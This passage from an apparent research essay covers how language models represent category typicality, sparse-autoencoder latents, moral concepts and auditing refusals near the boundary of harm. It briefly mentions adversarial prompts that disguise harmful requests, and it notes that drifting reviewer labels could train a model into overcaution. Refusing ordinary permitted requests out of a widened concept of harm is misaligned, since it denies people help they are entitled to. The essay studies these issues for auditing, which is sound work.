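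The researchers also found no significant relationship between ℒ and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, among 13 models (*r* = −0.20, *p* = 0.51). They take this as a sign that efficient compression doesn't make a model more capable. With so few models, though, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

### Almost every model says oak

More recently, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models to name one member of a category, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The study began with 44 models in July 2026 and by October covered 105, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, and 96 prompts. The plan was for every model to answer each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers.

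People's answers vary far more than the models' do. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers that American students gave when listing members of 20 of the same categories. Only 31% of the students began with oak when listing trees. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States first and the models' answers were split among Japan, France and Canada.

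This doesn't prove that models rank the members differently, because a model that always gave its top answer would say oak every time, even if it ranked every other tree exactly as people do. But some of the rankings do differ. When asked for a fruit, 14% of students said orange first, but models said it in only 3 of 828 answers. When models named something other than apple, they chose mango 77% of the time. When each model got one vote in 14 of the categories, the models' top answer matched people's in only 5.

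Word frequency explains the models' choices poorly. In only 14 of the 96 categories was the top answer also the most frequently used word among the answers given. Fine-tuning explains part of the concentration. For OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the share of answers that matched the other models' favourite rose from 23% to 54% after training on example conversations. Before this stage, the model already ranked the same favourite above the other common answers in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning seems mostly to have strengthened an existing preference.

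Asking for variety had a limited effect. When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Auditors who use one model to write test cases for another may therefore miss the cases that would reveal a problem, because both models may produce the same few examples.

### What low agreement means

Shani and colleagues treat the low correlations as a defect, because ranking a category's members by typicality helps people reason. The defect would be serious if it led models to draw worse inferences, but none of these studies tested that. A researcher could do so by adapting Rips's experiment. They could tell a model that the robins on an island have a disease and ask how likely the ducks are to catch it, then, in a separate conversation, say that the ducks have the disease and ask about the robins. If the model's answers showed the same asymmetry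 as people's, a low correlation between its vectors and human ratings would matter much less.

The correlations may also be low because of the kind of vectors used. In the study by Shani and colleagues, the static vectors of Llama 3 70B had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.16 with typicality. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied different vectors from the same model in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave the model several solved examples followed by a description of a thing, and recorded the activation from which the model would produce the thing's name. Similarities between these activations had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words were, compared with 0.46 for an older set of static vectors. The activations also predicted human ratings of specific features, such as the speed of animals, with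 a median correlation of 0.82.

Xu and colleagues didn't test typicality, so their results show only that a model can contain far more human-like information than its static vectors do. Context alone isn't enough to recover that information, because Shani and colleagues also tried vectors from sentences such as "This is a robin" and still found weak correlations. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether researchers measure distance from the category name or from the average member, since Vemuri and colleagues tried both and got comparable results.

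The higher correlations for direct ratings also suggest this, but they come from a different model and different items. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, whose activations are not public, and Shani and colleagues used only open models. The missing experiment would score the same items in one open model by all three methods. If the model's direct ratings matched people's and its distances did not, the distances would probably be at fault.

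Some disagreement about typicality is harmless. Gupta and colleagues point out that a researcher in Antarctica might well consider a penguin a typical bird. Speakers of different languages hardly agree on which vegetables are typical, but nobody would conclude that some of them lack the concept of a vegetable. There is no reason to expect a model trained on text from all over the world to match the students of one country. The correlation between the model's typicality judgments and those of one group of people is easier to interpret when compared with the correlation between that group and another.

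### What an auditor can learn from typicality

Measuring typicality is a good way to find out which members of a category a model treats as central and whether they are the ones its developers had in mind. It can't show whether the model's concept covers the intended cases, because a model might rank the least typical members exactly as people do and still exclude them from the category.

The ranking can help auditors decide where to look for such gaps. Suppose developers train a model not to help anyone make weapons, and most of their examples involve guns and bombs. In the ratings that Rosch and Mervis used, poison came 16th out of 20 weapons. If the model also treats poison as a poor example, it makes sense to test whether the model still follows the rule when a request involves poison. An auditor could do the same with moral categories by collecting ratings of how typical different kinds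 of harm or dishonesty are.

Close agreement with people about typicality isn't always desirable. A person who hears a rule about weapons may think of guns first and poison much later, if at all. The developers want the model to apply the rule equally firmly to both, so its refusals should depend less on typicality than people's first thoughts do.

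## Typicality as a test of features found by sparse autoencoders

A whole activation mixes everything a network represents about a word, which may be one reason distances between activations match human typicality so poorly. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active units out of many. Researchers hope that each unit, called a *latent*, stands for a single concept. If so, latents should match human concepts better than whole activations do, and an auditor could find the latent for harm and check which requests activate it.

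### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE first computes how active each latent is, then tries to rebuild the original activation from the latents:

*f* = τ(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *D f* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation, *f* lists how active each latent is, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. *E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of adjustable numbers. The function τ replaces negative numbers with zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. A latent is active if its number in *f* is above zero. Training adjusts the weights so that *x̂* stays close to *x* while few latents are active. Training uses no human labels or ratings.

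Suppose the activation is (3, 4), *b* is zero, and there are three latents. The rows of *E* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and *c* is (−4, −4, 0). The three sums are −1, 0 and 5, so only the third latent is active. If its column in *D* is (0.6, 0.8), the SAE rebuilds the activation as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4).

### Names from the best examples

To name a latent, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect passages that activate the latent, often the ones that activate it most, and have a person or a language model say what the passages have in common. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses a simpler version, labeling each latent with the five tokens that activated it most strongly in 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text.

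A name based on a latent's strongest activations describes its extreme cases. It doesn't show what activates the latent weakly, or which cases of the named concept don't activate it at all. Similarly, someone who had learned the word "weapon" only from guns, knives and bombs might not know whether it includes poison.

Weak activations carry some information. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at sets of five short texts, four of which activated a latent about equally strongly, and tried to pick out the fifth. Across 56 latents from a small language model, they were right 65% of the time, where guessing would score 20%. Their accuracy was higher on strong activations (78%), but it was well above chance even on weak ones.

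They also gave Llama 3.1 70B sets in which all five texts activated the latent. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, the model identified the weak one 51% of the time. The weakly activating texts were therefore often recognizably different, so a name that fits the strongly activating texts may not fit the weak ones.

Texts that should activate a latent but don't are harder to notice, because they never appear among its examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model read 15 texts that activated a latent in Gemma 2 2B and write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found 79% of a sample of the new texts that failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from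 its real examples, compared with 83% for those that did activate it.

Most of the latents did well on this test, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare latents and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Larger SAEs missed more on average, so adding latents doesn't solve the problem. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to stand for harmful requests. An auditor who reads only the texts that activate it can't tell whether it covers all harmful requests or an arbitrary subset.

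Some published names are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that a public database had labelled as web development instructions, though it responded to one programming language, Dart. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the published names didn't activate either latent.

An audit of another kind of learned concept suggests that such errors are common. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (*Gated Concept Adapters*, 2026) trained add-on networks that classify emotions, news stories and toxic comments using learned concepts. These concepts aren't SAE latents, but language models named them from similar evidence, including the phrases that activated them most. Automated auditors accepted 65% of 300 names under a strict standard and 71.3% under a looser one. The examples for a concept named "Oil" included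 welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse. Several examples for "Negative Moral Character / thank" were expressions of thanks.

The auditors checked each name only against the evidence shown to them, so even an accepted name may be wrong about the concept's boundary. But a concept can affect a model's output even when its name is unreliable. In the emotion task, removing the ten concepts that most supported a label lowered the label's probability by 0.28 on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.001.

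### Comparing words by the latents they share

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, avoided names altogether. They repeated the typicality test of Shani and colleagues, replacing the distances between activations with the overlap between sets of latents. For each word, they gave the model a sentence such as "This is a robin" and recorded every latent that was active on the tokens of "robin". They call this set the word's *signature*. To compare two signatures *A* and *B*, they used the Jaccard similarity,

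*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Suppose "bird" activates latents 1 to 5, and three kinds of bird have these invented signatures:

| Word | Active latents | Shared with "bird" | In either set | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
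| Owl | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Penguin | 1, 2, 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

The owl shares more latents with "bird" than the robin does, but scores lower because it has more latents of its own. A word's signature can also be larger when the model splits the word into several tokens, because it combines the latents from all of them.

The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a language model with only 270 million parameters, and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. For most categories, the correlation between Jaccard similarity and human typicality was close to zero. The Jaccard rankings agreed much better with rankings based on the model's own activations. This is partly expected, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct those activations.

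Bolik and colleagues also repeated the test of category boundaries, again scoring it by adjusted mutual information, where 1 is a perfect match. An appendix reports the same tests for seven other models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The correlations with typicality remained weak across models, layers and SAEs. The table shows how well each model's best layer recovered the human categories.

| Model | Whole activations | Best SAE | SAEs that beat whole activations |
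|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 | 0 of 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0 of 1 |

The best SAE did slightly better than whole activations in the three largest Gemma models and worse in the other five. Those leads may be partly luck, because the best SAE was picked from six, while there was only one set of whole activations. The small size of the main model therefore doesn't explain the results.

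The way overlap is measured might explain why the typicality order is missing. A signature records only whether a latent is active, not how strongly. If a latent for birds is very active for "robin" and barely active for "penguin", it counts equally in both signatures, although one would expect typicality to show up in that difference. Repeating the test with how strongly each latent is active would show whether the order is missing from the latents or only from the signatures.

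### Is a yellow shovel still a shovel?

A yellow shovel is as much a shovel as any other, so if each latent stands for one property, the phrase "yellow shovel" should activate the same latents as "shovel", plus some for "yellow". SAEs can work like this in simple conditions. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known features together. When an SAE had enough latents, a pair of features activated mostly the same latents as the two features did separately.

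They then built 200 phrases, each a real noun with up to five adjectives, and compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. The loss rate is the share of the noun's original latents that are no longer active once adjectives are added. If "shovel" alone activates 50 latents and 30 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the loss rate is 40%.

In Gemma 3 270M, the loss rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with each adjective, usually most with the first, and was often higher in deeper layers. The other models showed similar losses. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small allow only a fixed number of active latents, so a new one has to displace an old one. The Gemma SAEs have no such limit but lost latents at a similar rate.

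In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. Around 80% of these had ended up just below the threshold for being active. In Mistral 7B, nearly all such latents were far below the threshold.

The researchers tested whether latents interfere with one another and considered whether specific latents replace general ones, but neither explanation accounted for the whole pattern. Grammar may also play a part. In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows "a", and adding any adjective separates them. A latent that responds to nouns in this position would stop activating whatever the adjective meant, which would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. Comparing "a shovel" with "my shovel" would show how many latents change when the description of the object doesn't.

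The losses are good evidence that a signature isn't a list of independent properties. They are weaker evidence that latents are unlike human concepts, because people's concepts don't combine by simple addition either, as the example of brightly coloured pet fish showed.

### Nested and curved concepts

Human categories are often nested. Robins are birds, for example, and birds are animals. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues looked for this structure in SAEs trained on images (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, 2026). In most cases, they treated one latent as more general than another if it was usually active when the other was. Some of the resulting groups made sense, but five of the six kinds of SAE produced only shallow hierarchies, mostly of two levels. The other kind grouped various birds together and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also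 put angels with the birds, probably because of their wings.

A common problem was *absorption*, in which a specific latent is active and the general one isn't, even though both apply. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which the general latent becomes less active as the specific one becomes more active.

Absorption could distort a typicality test. If a model has a latent for robins but none for some rare bird, the robin latent might suppress the general bird latent while the rare bird activates it fully. The rare bird would then appear more typical than the robin. None of these studies tested whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to treat how strongly a latent activates as a direct measure of typicality.

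Other concepts vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges temperatures, colours and days of the week along curved lines and surfaces, with similar values close together. Each latent contributes only one direction, so following a curve takes several latents. In the SAEs they trained, each latent covered part of a curve, and many latents overlapped. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others indicated the decade.

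When a model arranges items along a curve, the number of latents two items share is a poor measure of how close they are on it. If different latents cover 20, 24 and 40 degrees, 20 shares no more latents with 24 than with 40, even though it is closer to 24. The same could happen with birds if the model arranges them along a curve from typical to unusual.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue for studying groups of latents. They fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they had not specified in advance. They regard this approach as a workaround, because many latents respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

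### Poor units or the wrong standard?

One explanation for the near-zero correlations is that latents are poor units for describing concepts. They miss cases they should cover, sometimes fail to activate when a more specific latent does, and split continuous concepts into pieces. If so, a model might have a good concept of a bird that no single latent represents.

The other explanation is that human typicality ratings are the wrong standard for a model's internal parts. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so its latents should reflect whatever distinctions the model makes, including ones that people don't. A latent that is active for every bird, regardless of how typical the bird is, could be enough for the model to infer that something lays eggs, because that inference doesn't require the latent to be more active for robins than for penguins.

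Both explanations predict low correlations with human ratings, so those correlations can't distinguish between them. An experiment that changes a latent and measures the effect on the model's output could. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) provide a suitable method in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They reconstruct an activation with the SAE, reconstruct it again without one latent, and compare the scores the model then gives to possible next tokens. They repeat this wherever the latent is active. Both reconstructions contain the SAE's errors, so any difference in the scores comes from the latent.

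Hoang and colleagues used this method on Gemma 2 2B and found that removing a latent rarely changed the output in the same way each time. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than latents linked to operations, such as copying a word. Even the orderly effects usually varied in several ways.

To apply the method to typicality, a researcher could choose a latent that seems to represent birds and is active for many kinds of bird. The researcher would have the model complete sentences such as "A robin is a kind of" and "A penguin is a kind of", with and without the latent, and record how much removing it lowered the score for "bird" in each case. For comparison, the researcher would also remove another latent that was equally active.

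If the score fell by about the same amount for every bird, the latent would be a good unit, and its lack of a typicality order would not be a defect. If the score fell most for robins and least for penguins, the latent's effects would have a human-like order that did not appear in the signatures. If the score fell only for an arbitrary selection of birds, or the effects pointed in unrelated directions, the latent would be a poor unit by any standard.

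The latent may not be active for penguins, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing. If so, the researcher could switch it on and see whether the score for "bird" rises. The test would also need several wordings, because *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports that the effects of changing latents in multiple-choice questions weren't stable when the format or the order of the answers changed.

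Removing one latent might also have little effect because others carry the same information. The researcher could then remove a group of latents, chosen with Bhalla and colleagues' method. If removing the group had a consistent effect across typical and unusual birds, but removing any single latent did not, the model would have a usable concept of a bird, and the researcher would have been wrong to look for it in just one latent.

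## Moral concepts and the boundary of harm

People agree much less about moral categories, even after careful thought, than about whether a penguin is a bird, though almost everyone finds a penguin an odd example of one. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) describes a news report like this: gunmen shoot an army general outside his home, and a militant group claims responsibility. One published definition of terrorism covers the attack, and another excludes it because the victim was a soldier. An auditor must choose between these definitions before testing whether a model has the right concept of terrorism.

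The boundary of a moral category also matters more than its centre. Developers can easily check that a model refuses to help with a stabbing, but they have more trouble checking requests near the boundary, where a small difference in the concept determines whether the model helps.

An unusual example of harm can still be serious. When people think of harm, they probably don't think of removing an allergy warning from someone's medical record, but doing so could kill the patient.

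### Separating typicality from severity

Many typical harms are also severe, so a model that responds to one quality can appear to respond to the other. An auditor can separate the two with requests like these:

| | Typical harm | Atypical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Stab a neighbour | Delete the allergy warning from a neighbour's medical record |
| Mild | Shove a neighbour | Give a neighbour the wrong bus times |

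A fifth request, to write a play in which someone stabs a neighbour, is harmless but sounds violent. The auditor would need many requests of each kind. The auditor's own guesses about how typical and how severe each harm is might be wrong, so one group of people should rate typicality and another should rate severity.

The auditor then asks the model for help with each request and records how often it refuses. The refusal rates below are invented. The typicality effect is the average refusal rate for the two typical harms minus the average for the two atypical ones. The severity effect compares the severe harms with the mild ones in the same way.

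| What the model responds to | Stab | Delete warning | Shove | Wrong bus times | Play | Typicality effect | Severity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Typicality | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Violent words | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Typicality and severity, added together | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
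| Severity, but only in typical cases | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whether anyone is harmed at all | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers would probably want the first pattern. A model with the second would refuse to help with a shove three times as often as with deleting the allergy warning. Only the play distinguishes that model from one that responds to violent words. The fourth and fifth patterns have the same two averages, so the auditor must also check the severe but atypical request, which the fifth model refuses only 30% of the time.

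The last pattern would be correct if the question were "Would this harm someone?", because all four acts would. But if the model refused requests in this pattern, it would be treating the bus times as seriously as the stabbing. An auditor should therefore ask the model both to classify the acts and to help with them.

For the mild cases, the spread of people's answers matters as well as the majority answer. If 60% of people say that giving the wrong bus times is harmful, a model whose answer is always "harmful" matches the majority but does not reflect the disagreement. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) compared one language model with people on 25 normatively sensitive concepts and found that the model's responses varied less on every one.

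### Moral categories inside models

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) looked for human-like moral categories inside 23 language models. They tested whether each model separates opposed moral categories and preserves the order from typical to less typical cases within each category. Models often failed these tests, regardless of their size or the extent of their alignment training.

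The researchers then compared two ways to train a model on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Standard behavioural training teaches the model to give the intended judgments. Their own method, *representational similarity optimization*, doesn't use the model's replies and changes its internal representations to match how people's judgments group the cases. For example, if people judge lying to a friend and cheating in an exam to be similar, and returning a lost wallet to be very different, the training should move the model's representations of the first two closer together and the third further away.

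Behavioural training taught the models the intended judgments but left their internal categories largely unchanged. It also made them more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests. The new method improved explicit judgments less, but it consistently made models of several sizes more robust to several kinds of attack. An auditor who tested only moral judgments would have preferred the more vulnerable models.

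Both methods used the same annotations, so the data can't explain the difference. But the methods differ in more than their use of typicality, because only one changes representations directly. A third version could pull all the wrong acts into one tight group and all the acceptable ones into another, without ordering the acts within either group. If that made models equally robust, the typicality order would contribute little to the improvement.

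Three of the same researchers also tried a narrower change, using sparse autoencoders to find moral features in Qwen3-8B and rearranging the relationships among them to match human judgments (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026). The changed model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial test. Features can therefore help change a model's behaviour, even though the overlap between them is a poor guide to typicality in everyday categories like birds.

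Other work finds more moral structure. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of open models for each of six kinds of moral concern, including fairness and loyalty. Each classifier finds a direction in the activations that marks one concern, and the six directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine of 0.26. This is compatible with the failures in the 23 models because each category combines a virtue with its opposite, such as care with harm. A model could distinguish the care/harm category from the loyalty/betrayal category without clearly separating care from harm.

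The role of a representation can also change during training. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) studies models that change their verdict on an event when someone describes it in different moral terms. In a pretrained model, this framing was detectable in the activations, but its representation had no causal effect on the model's judgment. After instruction tuning, the same representation did affect the judgment. An auditor who finds the same moral categories before and after training therefore can't assume that the model uses them in the same way.

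### What happens when harm becomes rare

People's concepts can shift within an hour or so. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students. By the last 200, those students were calling some dots blue that they would have rejected at the start. Students who saw a steady proportion of blue dots hardly changed their judgments.

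The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when they told students to be consistent, and when they also paid them for consistency. It appeared whether the decline was gradual or sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complex concepts. In one experiment, participants judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see more of the neutral faces as threats. In another, participants decided which of 240 proposed studies researchers should be allowed to carry out. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

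Range-frequency theory offers an explanation, which is that people judge a case partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. Suppose a proposal scores 4 for how unethical it is, and earlier proposals ranged from 0 to 10. Its position in the range is 0.4. If 40% of the earlier proposals scored lower, its rank is also 0.4, and the average of the two is 0.4. Now suppose unethical proposals become rare, so that 90% of the earlier ones score lower. The proposal's position is still 0.4, but its rank rises to 0.9 and the average to 0.65. A reviewer who rejects any proposal with an average above 0.5 would now reject this one.

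The theory also suggests a remedy. If the reviewer had seen a few proposals that scored 50, the position in the range would have fallen to 0.08 and the average to 0.49. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes a 2022 study by Levari in which widening the range of the rare category in this way reduced or eliminated the effect.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report that in many experiments, mostly on visual search, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Feedback seems to influence which effect occurs. Albrecht and Spektor explain that concepts tend to widen when people aren't told the correct answers, and that feedback can reverse this.

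### The same test on a small network

At the 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference, Albrecht and Spektor presented a test for the effect in an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence and keeps some memory of it. The inputs were numbers from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 mostly belonged to one category. The two halves of the range were equally common in the first 500 training examples, but only 10% of the last 500 came from the upper half. The researchers then tested the network without feedback on numbers with the same imbalance.

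The network favoured the common category, the reverse of what people did with the dots. It recognized essentially all members of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. Learning by reducing errors encourages this, because when a case fits both categories equally well and 90% of all cases belong to the common one, guessing the common category will be right nine times out of ten.

The 61% figure is an uncertain measure of the size of the shift. The network put about 99 of the 999 test numbers in the rare category, judging from the reported figures. Roughly 100 of the test numbers came from the upper half of the range, so a boundary still at 0.5 would have given almost the same count. The results list 161 numbers as members of the rare category, perhaps because labels near the midpoint were partly random. If so, the network may have missed mainly numbers just below 0.5 that happened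 to get the rare label. Either way, its concept of the rare category didn't widen as people's did.

This network had a single recurrent unit, though Albrecht and Spektor report that larger versions behaved similarly. The result is weak evidence about language models, which can read hundreds of earlier cases in one prompt.

### Screening mostly harmless messages

When a model screens messages, the direction of any shift in its concept of harm would matter greatly, because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful and another 2,000 are harmless but borderline. If the concept widened to include half of the borderline messages, the model would raise 1,000 false alarms while catching at most 100 harmful messages. If it narrowed to exclude a third of the harmful messages, the model would miss about 33.

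A language model that reads each message in a separate conversation can't be influenced by how rare harm was in earlier messages, as long as its weights stay the same. Such influence is more likely when it reads many messages in one prompt. Mamaev and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 texts in batches of up to 50 and found that, on a set of possible fake news claims, it tended to give a whole batch the same label. When they ran one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

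To test for a shift, an auditor could put the same borderline messages at the end of two long prompts, one in which half of the earlier messages are harmful and one in which 5% are. The auditor would also show each borderline message on its own. More refusals after the mostly harmless prompt would suggest that the model's judgments shift in the same direction as people's, and fewer would suggest that they shift in the opposite direction.

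Human reviewers could introduce the effect into a model that would not otherwise show it. As a model improves, its reviewers see fewer harmful replies and may start to mark ambiguous ones as harmful. The model would then appear to have improved less than it had, and further training on those labels would make it overcautious. Developers could detect this by regularly mixing in old replies and checking whether reviewers still label them the same way.

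### A model's own definition and a supplied one

Developers can also try to set the boundary by writing a definition into the prompt. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested the effect of using the wrong definition. They gave nine models messages from five collections, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content, and then replaced those definitions with ones from elsewhere. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

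| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Bias towards the toxic label, in percentage points | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection's own | 82.0% | reference | 88.1 |
| Twitter hate speech (narrow) | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech (narrow) | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| General toxicity (broad) | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5 |

The models at least partly followed the wrong definitions, applying the label less often under narrow ones and more often under broad ones, but their confidence barely changed. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a person who has to use a narrow definition can be sure that a message doesn't meet it and still think the definition is bad. Casanova and colleagues likewise suggest that the ratings reflect certainty given the instructions. Confidence therefore does little to reveal that someone has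 given a model the wrong policy.

The models' own concepts still had a strong influence. Adding definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models had got wrong without a definition. It corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. The researchers also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words. Models whose explanations were closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections). Asking for such an explanation takes little effort and is a useful first step in an audit.

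These nine models are now old, but newer ones also change their labels when the definition changes. Mamaev and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts. As a control, they reworded a definition without changing its requirements. For terrorism, switching definitions changed 22% to 41% of the labels, depending on the model, while rewording changed 11% to 14%. For hate speech, switching changed 3% to 5% and rewording changed 1% to 2%. The hate speech figures are low partly because of the choice of texts, since the models found hate speech in at most 3.3% of them under any definition.

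Models are much less likely to adopt a completely different meaning for a familiar word. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the category definitions in three collections of political texts, so that the label "rally", for example, might come with the definition of another kind of protest. On the protest collection, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 11% of the texts and kept to the original labels for 56%. Fine-tuning on the original labels increased how often models followed the old meanings by 5 to 29 percentage points across two models and three collections. Models followed the new definitions much more often when the prompt also included examples labelled in the new way.

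Mishra and colleagues used older open models, so newer ones might do better. But the two sets of results are compatible, because shifting a concept's boundary is a smaller change than replacing the concept. A developer whose policy uses "harm" in an unusual sense should probably choose a different word or add examples, and then check that the model's answers changed.

The requests about the neighbour can serve as that check. An auditor could give them to a model first without a definition and then with one that limits harm to physical injury. The model should stop classifying the wrong bus times as harm but still count deleting the allergy warning, which could cause an injury. If it excludes both, it may be applying "physical injury" only to violence.

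### Should models copy human moral prototypes?

The best argument for copying human moral concepts is practical. People can usually recognize a harmful intention in an unfamiliar form, and Li and colleagues made models more robust by bringing the models' internal categories closer to people's. Developers also write their policies in ordinary language, so a model that understands "cruel" or "deceptive" roughly as people do needs fewer special instructions. Its users can also better predict what it will do.

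One objection is that human judgments show what people think, which may differ from what is right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) discusses a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments that its creators released as a record of participants' views rather than a standard to follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the criticism that followed when researchers presented a model trained on such data as a future source of moral judgment. The people who made the judgments also came from a narrow range of backgrounds.

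It is also unclear whose prototypes a model should copy. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. Averaging over more countries would make the sample fairer, but the average might match nobody's concept. People's judgments also change with what they have recently seen, as the experiments with dots and research proposals showed. Reviewers who rarely see real harm might come to use a wider concept of it than they did a month earlier, and a model trained on their judgments might learn that wider concept.

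These objections apply much more strongly to using prototypes to decide how a model should act than to using them to help it recognize what is happening. A model can learn from people which acts are alike, while its developers decide where the boundary lies and make the firmness of a refusal depend on severity. It is an open question whether training can keep recognition separate from decisions about how to act. An auditor could help answer it by giving a model the requests about the neighbour before and after representational training. If the model became better at resisting disguised requests for help with a stabbing but more willing to delete the allergy warning, it would have learned to treat unusual harms as less serious.

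## Shepard's law: how generalization falls with distance

Training a model to refuse help with a stabbing may or may not teach it to refuse help with deleting an allergy warning. Psychologists have long studied how far animals generalize from their training. They train an animal to respond to one stimulus, present increasingly different ones, and record how the response weakens. The resulting curve is called a *generalization gradient*.

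In eyeblink conditioning, for example, an experimenter plays a tone before each puff of air to an animal's eye until the animal blinks at the tone alone. In *Stimulus Generalization in Mice during Pavlovian Eyeblink Conditioning*, mice trained on a 10 kHz tone blinked on 67% of trials at 10 kHz, 38% at 2 kHz and 55% at 20 kHz.

This gradient is lopsided if we measure distance in kilohertz, because the 20 kHz tone is further than the 2 kHz tone from the 10 kHz training tone but produced more blinking. It looks more even in octaves (doublings of frequency). The 20 kHz tone is one octave above the training tone and the 2 kHz tone is 2.3 octaves below it, so blinking fell by about 12 percentage points per octave in both directions. Two tones are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but they show how much that shape depends on the scale used to measure distance.

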